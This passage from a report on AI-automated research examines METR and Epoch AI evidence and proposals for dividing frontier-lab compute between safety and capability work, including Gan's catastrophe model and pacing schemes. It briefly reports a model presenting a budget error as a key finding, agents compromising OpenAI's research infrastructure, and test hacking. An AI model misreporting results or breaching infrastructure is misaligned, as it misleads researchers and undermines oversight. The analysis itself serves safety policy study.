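Other evidence is compatible with a smaller number. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, but METR (2026) had found in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), also of METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code was as good and as concise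 as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

If these estimates are roughly right, the need for judgement hasn't prevented a large acceleration in capability research. Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the core of model training by itself, so people still do the most important part. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, the kind Carlsmith considers easiest to evaluate, so the result provides little evidence about conceptual alignment work.

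The assessment still requires much judgement after the measurements are done. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. More benchmark runs wouldn't settle whether either threshold has been reached.

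### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong reports that in the November 2026 results, none of six recent models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's estimate for Anthropic uses a version of the same index, so a given rise in the score may mean quite different gains in real work.

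The failures were often errors of judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Anyone who read only the conclusion would have been misled, and another thousand runs with the same budget would have made the false finding look better supported.

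Extra compute also didn't make up for missing ideas in another Epoch AI test. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that technique did, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The comparison is demanding because it is with a human success, and leaves out the researchers who looked for something as good and didn't find it.

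An average of 82% also doesn't mean agents have taken over 82% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that the remaining items may be the hardest and that a person must still find and fix each mistake. If finding and fixing mistakes takes a third as long as doing the task from scratch, agents can at most triple what each person produces. Epoch AI has partly handed over one task to agents, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try.

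## Dividing compute between capability and safety research

A safety team can use only the compute its company gives it, even if it has good experiments and enough reviewers. Outsiders know very little about how any company divides its chips between safety research, capability research and paying customers.

### One week at Anthropic

The best public figure covers one week at one company. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* recommended that labs report how much of their research and development AI performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. One of the company's reasons for including compute is that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

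According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute from 13 to 20 July. AI-driven research took about 12%. R&D compute excludes the chips that served customers. If customers used about a third of Anthropic's compute that week, safety work used about 4% of all its compute.

Neither percentage is the share of the research agents' inference that went to safety. A safety project run by an agent could count towards both, and the overlap could be anything from nothing to the full 6%. The table shows what that means for the number of agents, using Epoch AI's estimate of 1.2 million H100-equivalents for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 and assuming that two-thirds of the fleet does R&D. At two H100-equivalents per copy, as in the earlier estimate, 12% of the R&D compute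 would run 48,000 copies.

| Who did the safety work | Safety's share of AI-driven research | Copies working on safety |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0% | 0 |
| The same mix of people and agents as in other research | 6% | 2,900 |
| Agents only | 50% | 24,000 |

The copy counts are too high if the 12% includes experiments that agents launched, and too low if the fleet had grown by July, as it almost certainly had. The middle row seems the most natural guess, but the published figures don't support it over the others.

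Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, according to Campbell (2026). This is a share of work, whereas the 12% is a share of compute, and the two figures are from different months. Both could be right if agents lead many small projects while people control the largest training runs.

The 6% figure probably understates how much effort goes into safety, because theory and reading transcripts use almost no experiment compute. In Anthropic's August study, working on one alignment failure cost about $1,100 in inference and training, so a company could run hundreds of such projects without visibly changing its safety share. One large capability training run could lower the share for a week even if the safety team was working as usual. But the figure might also make the company look better than it should, if it includes safety work that customers would have demanded anyway.

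### Work that serves both ends

Much research makes a model both safer and more useful. An agent that ignores instructions hidden in a web page is harder to attack and easier to sell. An agent that doesn't hack its tests is more honest, and its code is more likely to work. A company could reasonably record work on either trait as safety or capability research.

Inference is even harder to divide than experiments, because every team uses the same internal agents. Suppose the agents spend 5 hours working for the safety team, 65 for the capability team, and 30 fixing tools that both teams need. Safety's share is 5% if it gets no credit for the shared tools, about 7% if the teams split the shared hours in proportion to their own, and 35% if all work that helps the safety team counts as safety.

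Monitoring raises a similar problem. The Rundown AI reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies widely between workloads. If Anthropic monitored all of its AI-driven research at that rate, and the 12% of R&D compute that this research uses were all inference, the monitors would use the equivalent of 2.4% of its R&D compute, or two-fifths of the amount used for all its safety work. Monitoring makes research agents safer to use, but it doesn't produce methods for aligning their successors.

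*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for tracking how companies divide their compute. Each company would log every workload, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. AI and human reviewers would classify the workloads, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor verify them. The percentages in the table are hypothetical examples from the paper, showing a company before and after it moves compute away from capability research. The columns add up to slightly less than 100.

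| Category | What it covers | Example before | Example after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Chat products, coding tools and API requests | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability R&D | All R&D that doesn't qualify as non-capability | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capability R&D | R&D that does very little to advance capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | Spare, broken or newly installed chips | 7% | 7% |

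Dean and Larsen also count customer traffic as capability compute if the company later trains on it. Mixed projects count too, since their definition covers any compute with a positive effect on capability. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend this kind of strictness because they think missing work that speeds up AI progress is much worse than restricting some work that doesn't. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but then safety work wouldn't be exempt, and the company couldn't use its remaining chips for it.

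In the "before" example, non-capability research takes 4 of the 68 points that go to R&D, or 6%, the same as Anthropic's figure for safety. The match doesn't mean much, because Anthropic may count mixed projects as safety, in which case its share would be lower under the stricter rule. Some non-capability research may also have nothing to do with safety.

The scheme does offer a way to measure what share of inference goes to safety. Dean and Larsen would divide internal inference into capability and safety. Internal inference covers evaluations, coding agents and the answers that models generate during reinforcement learning. Each log entry would link an agent to the jobs it launched, so an auditor could trace the agent's work to the experiment it served. This wouldn't settle how to classify an agent's work fixing a tool that everyone uses.

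A company under pressure would have good reasons to mislabel its work. Dean and Larsen suggest that each report describe about 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. A disguised capability project that used 1% of the non-capability total would appear in about a quarter of the reports, so it would be hard to hide for a year, though the auditor would still have to recognise it. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of a company's total compute, the error could exceed the entire 4% that goes to non-capability research in their example. The audit could then verify a large cut in capability research but not a small safety programme.

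### Where the compute went in August

OpenAI has published a rare record of what happens when a company restricts one use of its chips. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. On 7 August, it confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

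In the following week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that for every 100 units of compute the workloads used before the restriction, the allocation to Astra-class models fell from about 25 units to 10, while the allocation to other models rose from about 75 to 87. The total fell by only about 2 units.

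The evidence covers one week and only reinforcement learning workloads. Most of the Astra experiments between 20 July and 6 August tested new safety and security measures, so the restriction may have displaced some safety work, not only capability research. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase elsewhere went to safety.

OpenAI seems to have found another use for the chips without much trouble. A limit on one model or one kind of training will mostly move compute to the next most attractive project unless the limit also specifies where the compute should go.

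### Whether a constant share is enough

A company that keeps safety at a constant share of its compute still gives it far more compute every year. By You's estimate, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. A constant 4% share would have grown from $17 million to $1.6 billion a year. Better agents also get more research out of each chip. Safety research might keep pace with capability research automatically, because the same agents speed up both.

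There is a decent argument that safety would even gain ground. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

progress in capability software ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Ten times the labour with the same experiment compute would then make this progress 3.5 times faster. If safety research depends more on labour and less on large experiments, with exponents of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for experiment compute, the same increase would make it 6.3 times faster.

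But this assumes that agents are equally good at both. If agents are half as productive in safety research, perhaps because its results are harder to score, safety gets only five times the labour and goes 3.6 times faster, so the advantage disappears. The exponents for safety and the factor of a half are invented. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capability more than safety, and proposes that companies start tracking measures that could show this.

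Speeding up capability and safety research equally wouldn't be enough if each new generation of models needed more safety research. For example, a generation might take a year to build and need 100 units of safety research, which is all the safety team can produce in a year. If agents make both kinds of research four times faster, a generation takes three months and the team still produces 100 units in that time, so safety keeps up. But if the amount needed grows by 50% with each generation, the fifth needs 506 units and the team still produces 100.

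A constant share of compute could also turn out to be more than safety research needs. If somebody finds a method of supervision that works for every later generation of AI systems, the need for new safety research falls. Whether a constant share is enough therefore depends on how fast the alignment problem grows, which can't be inferred from the growth of the compute budget. Safety research would also fall behind capability research if more of it depended on human review, which doesn't speed up with the agents.

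It isn't clear that a company would hold safety research's share of compute constant. Tadepalli argues that if AI makes Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to expand its R&D compute in proportion. In Greenblatt's model, quadrupling labour makes progress 2.1 times faster if compute stays fixed and 4 times faster if compute also quadruples. Each improvement in the agents therefore gives capability teams a better case for more chips. Safety teams could make the same case, but their results don't bring in revenue as directly.

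A company might also fund safety research only where misalignment interferes with its products. It would then fund a good deal of work on prompt injection and reward hacking, but much less on whether a model is hiding its goals. OpenAI's experience with its 2023 Superalignment pledge suggests that even a stated share of compute has little effect unless someone can enforce it.

### Gan's model of who should give up compute

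In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out whose share of compute should shrink if safety research is to get more. Gan imagines a regulator who divides one lab's compute during a dangerous "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do the work of a coder and ends when AI surpasses top experts.

At "full speed", the lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and the period lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months. The pace of capability research is

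pace = φ × √(x × K)

where x is the capability share, K is the lab's total compute and φ is the productivity of the current model as a researcher, which rises tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, halving the capability share cuts the pace by 29% instead of by half. Compute also keeps growing while the slower lab works, so the lab finishes only 4.1 months late.

The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The chance of it in any month has two sources. One depends on how long the lab operates models at a dangerous level, and the other on how much capability it adds. Safety knowledge, S, shrinks both:

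monthly danger = (danger from time spent + danger from new capability) × e^(−S)

Adding up the danger over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Safety knowledge grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

where s is the safety share. Half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute, for instance because the lab learns from watching its deployed models. The other half has diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore increases learning by only about a fifth.

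The regulator can take the extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when the lab reaches each capability milestone, while taking it from capability research slows the lab down. The slowdown gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but also keeps the lab at each dangerous level for longer. On balance, in Gan's baseline, a unit of compute taken from capability research cuts the hazard by 25% more than one taken from customers.

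Slowing research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and possibly for more chips. Once the takeoff period ends, the lab no longer needs its capability compute. If all of it can then serve customers, their share of the lab's compute rises from 45% to 95%, so each month of delay hurts them much more than if none of it can and their share stays at 45%.

Gan compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research, measuring how much hazard each option removes per unit of service that customers lose. If all the freed chips can serve customers, the figure is 0.084 for customer compute and 0.062 for capability research compute, so the compute should come from customers. If none of them can, the figure for capability research is 0.111, and compute should come from there as well. The two options break even when customers get 63.5% of the compute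 after the period ends.

Anthropic's share prospectus supports both cases. Gan quotes its description of the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" and its warning that some infrastructure might prove poorly suited to the company's later needs. OpenAI's experience in August shows that a company can easily move chips between research projects. Moving them from training to serving customers may be harder.

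The answer also depends on how much compute capability research already has, because a small cut to a large share causes little delay. If that share is above about 64%, capability research is the better source of compute for safety work, even if customers could use every chip it frees. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. So the model's main answer, that the compute should come from customers, is probably wrong for Anthropic, the only lab whose accounts Gan could check.

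### What the drop from 75% to 51% depends on

In the main comparison, Gan lets the regulator reduce customers' services over the takeoff period by 11.5%. At a constant rate, this allows 14.8% of compute to go to safety and leaves 35.2% for customers. The regulator does better by using more of the safety compute early, since knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. The table gives the results, along with the effect of a 12-month pause before the takeoff period, which the model assumes rather than derives.

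| Policy | Probability of catastrophe, high-risk case | Low-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 25% |
| More safety compute, taken from customers and spent early | 51% | 14% |
| 12-month pause at the start (assumed) | 40% | 10% |

The policy cuts the cumulative hazard by nearly half in both cases, although the fall in risk from 75% to 51% looks much larger than the fall from 25% to 14%. The hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the high-risk case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the low-risk case. Gan also finds that, at this budget, letting the regulator cut capability research as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point.

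Gan says that the starting probabilities are judgements. The 75% and the 40% both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would produce the 40%, which assumes that safety research is quite productive. A reader who doubts that an extra year would help much also has reason to doubt that tripling the safety share would.

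The benefit of giving safety more compute also depends heavily on how much of the learning needs no dedicated compute. In Gan's formula, where that share is half, giving safety a constant 14.8% of compute instead of 5% cuts the monthly danger at month 18 by 43%. If the share were three-quarters, the same increase would cut the danger by only 24%.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, that safety knowledge never goes out of date, and that the regulator can see exactly how the lab uses its chips. The last assumption is optimistic because mixed projects are hard to classify. Gan does test some alternatives, and finds that a constant safety share, fixed before anyone knows how well safety research works, usually does only slightly worse than a better-informed choice. But the gap can be larger if safety research also advances capability, as mixed projects do.

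The most important assumption in the constant-share argument is that safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. Over 18 months at full speed in Gan's model, compute grows eightfold and the AI becomes ten times as productive a researcher, so capability research becomes about 28 times as fast for a given share of compute. Safety learning at a constant 5% doesn't speed up. Gan's model assumes that the growing safety problem cancels out any benefit to safety from more compute and better agents, so it doesn't test whether safety labour keeps pace with capability labour. If AI agents speed up safety research even moderately, a given share achieves more than Gan's figures suggest, though full speed also becomes less dangerous.

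### Minimum shares and slower development

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of "pacing the frontier". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, take pacing to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability appear. They think it may be good to start with American companies alone. They argue that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy and less advanced methods to steal.

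Gan summarises the group's proposals as minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research, limits on which model a lab may use for research, and a ceiling on monthly risk. Together, the two minimum shares cap capability research. If a regulator required 50% for customers and 10% for safety, capability research could have at most 40%. A minimum for safety alone would be much weaker, because the lab could take the compute from customers and keep its capability research at full speed. In Gan's baseline, that might be the right choice.

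Comparing proposed shares is difficult because people state them for different pools. The table converts the figures given so far.

| Case | Share of all compute | Share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety work, one week in July 2026 | about 4% | 6% |
| Non-capability research in Dean and Larsen's example, before | 4% | 6% |
| Non-capability research in Dean and Larsen's example, after | 11% | 37% |
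| Safety research at Gan's full speed | 5% | 9% |
| Safety research in Gan's model, with customers paying a constant share | 15% | 23% |

Gan also cites Bengio and colleagues, who called in 2024 for companies to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. If that target applied to compute, Anthropic would have to increase its July share more than fivefold. Dean and Larsen's "after" example would meet the target, but mostly because capability research shrinks. Of the roughly 45 percentage points cut from capability research, 32 go to customers and only 7 to non-capability research.

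Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more emphasis on time. In September 2026 he called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown, and according to Gan, he wants them to use the extra time for safety research. Anthropic had already argued for having the option of a slowdown or pause so that alignment research could keep up. The Decoder quotes the company as saying that whether alignment can be solved under full self-improvement, when AI systems develop their own successors, is "something we are least certain about".

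A slowdown and a larger share of compute for safety can substitute for each other to some extent. In Gan's high-risk case, a year's pause with the safety share unchanged leaves a 40% chance of catastrophe, while roughly tripling the safety share with no delay leaves 51%. Gan assumed the effect of the pause, so this comparison is not evidence that time works better, but it does show what follows from accepting the AI Futures Project's judgement about a pause. A slowdown also allows more time for work that extra compute can't speed up, such as human review and experiments that have to run in sequence.

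Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to prepare a more durable policy.

The opposite approach is to race ahead and do the safety work at the end. The pseudonymous writer CA23 believes this is Anthropic's real strategy. On this view, Anthropic would build the most capable AI it can control, then pause and do alignment research until its lead runs out. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 objects that the lead will probably be less than a month.

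Giving safety research all of a lab's chips for one month can provide more compute than giving it a small share for much longer. If R&D compute doubles every six months, starting from one unit a month, giving safety 6% of it for 18 months would provide 3.6 units, and giving safety everything for the following month would provide 8.5. But few chains of dependent experiments fit into a month, and the safety team would have had no practice with so many chips. Its findings would also come too late to protect the lab during the previous 18 months. Gan's result on using safety compute early counts against the strategy for the same reason.

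Labs could also limit what their models can do instead of how they use their chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Each lab would promise not to pass a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A lab that had reached its limit could therefore move its chips into reinforcement learning and keep making its models more capable. Compute accounts and loss limits complement each other fairly well, because the accounts would reveal such a move, while a loss limit might catch an algorithm that got twice as much capability from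 the same chips, which the accounts would miss.

### One project with the whole fleet

By the estimates given earlier, the five leading American labs had a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A single project that controlled all of this compute and gave 5% of it to safety agents could run about 150,000 copies. Five separate labs that each gave 5% could run the same total number, so merging the labs wouldn't add any safety agents.

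Merging the five labs into a single project would remove some duplication, because they now solve many of the same problems in secret. More importantly, the project could change the share of compute it gives to safety research without worrying that a rival would overtake it. It could also pause capability research altogether and work on alignment for as long as it liked.

The rival appears in Gan's model only as a deadline, which bars the lab from reaching any milestone more than 12 months late. The longest delay under the main policies is 5.5 months, so removing the rival would change nothing by itself. The budget for lost customer services is the constraint that limits the regulator.

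A single project might well have a larger budget, since its customers couldn't switch to a competitor. That would weaken the case for taking safety compute from customers. Gan finds that if customers can lose 34.5% of their services instead of 11.5%, capability research becomes the better source of additional safety compute, whatever happens to the freed chips afterwards. By then, customers have lost so much that taking more from them would be very damaging.

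A single project would lose some protection against mistakes, because other labs' models could no longer catch the errors that all its own copies miss. If it misjudged how much safety research it needed, no other lab would be devoting a different share of compute to that research. Westover and Sheffield value outside access to AI models partly because it spreads power, as well as information about what the models can do. A single project could restrict the spread of both.

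Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A project that controlled only these five labs' chips could still face a rival if someone else assembled enough of the rest.
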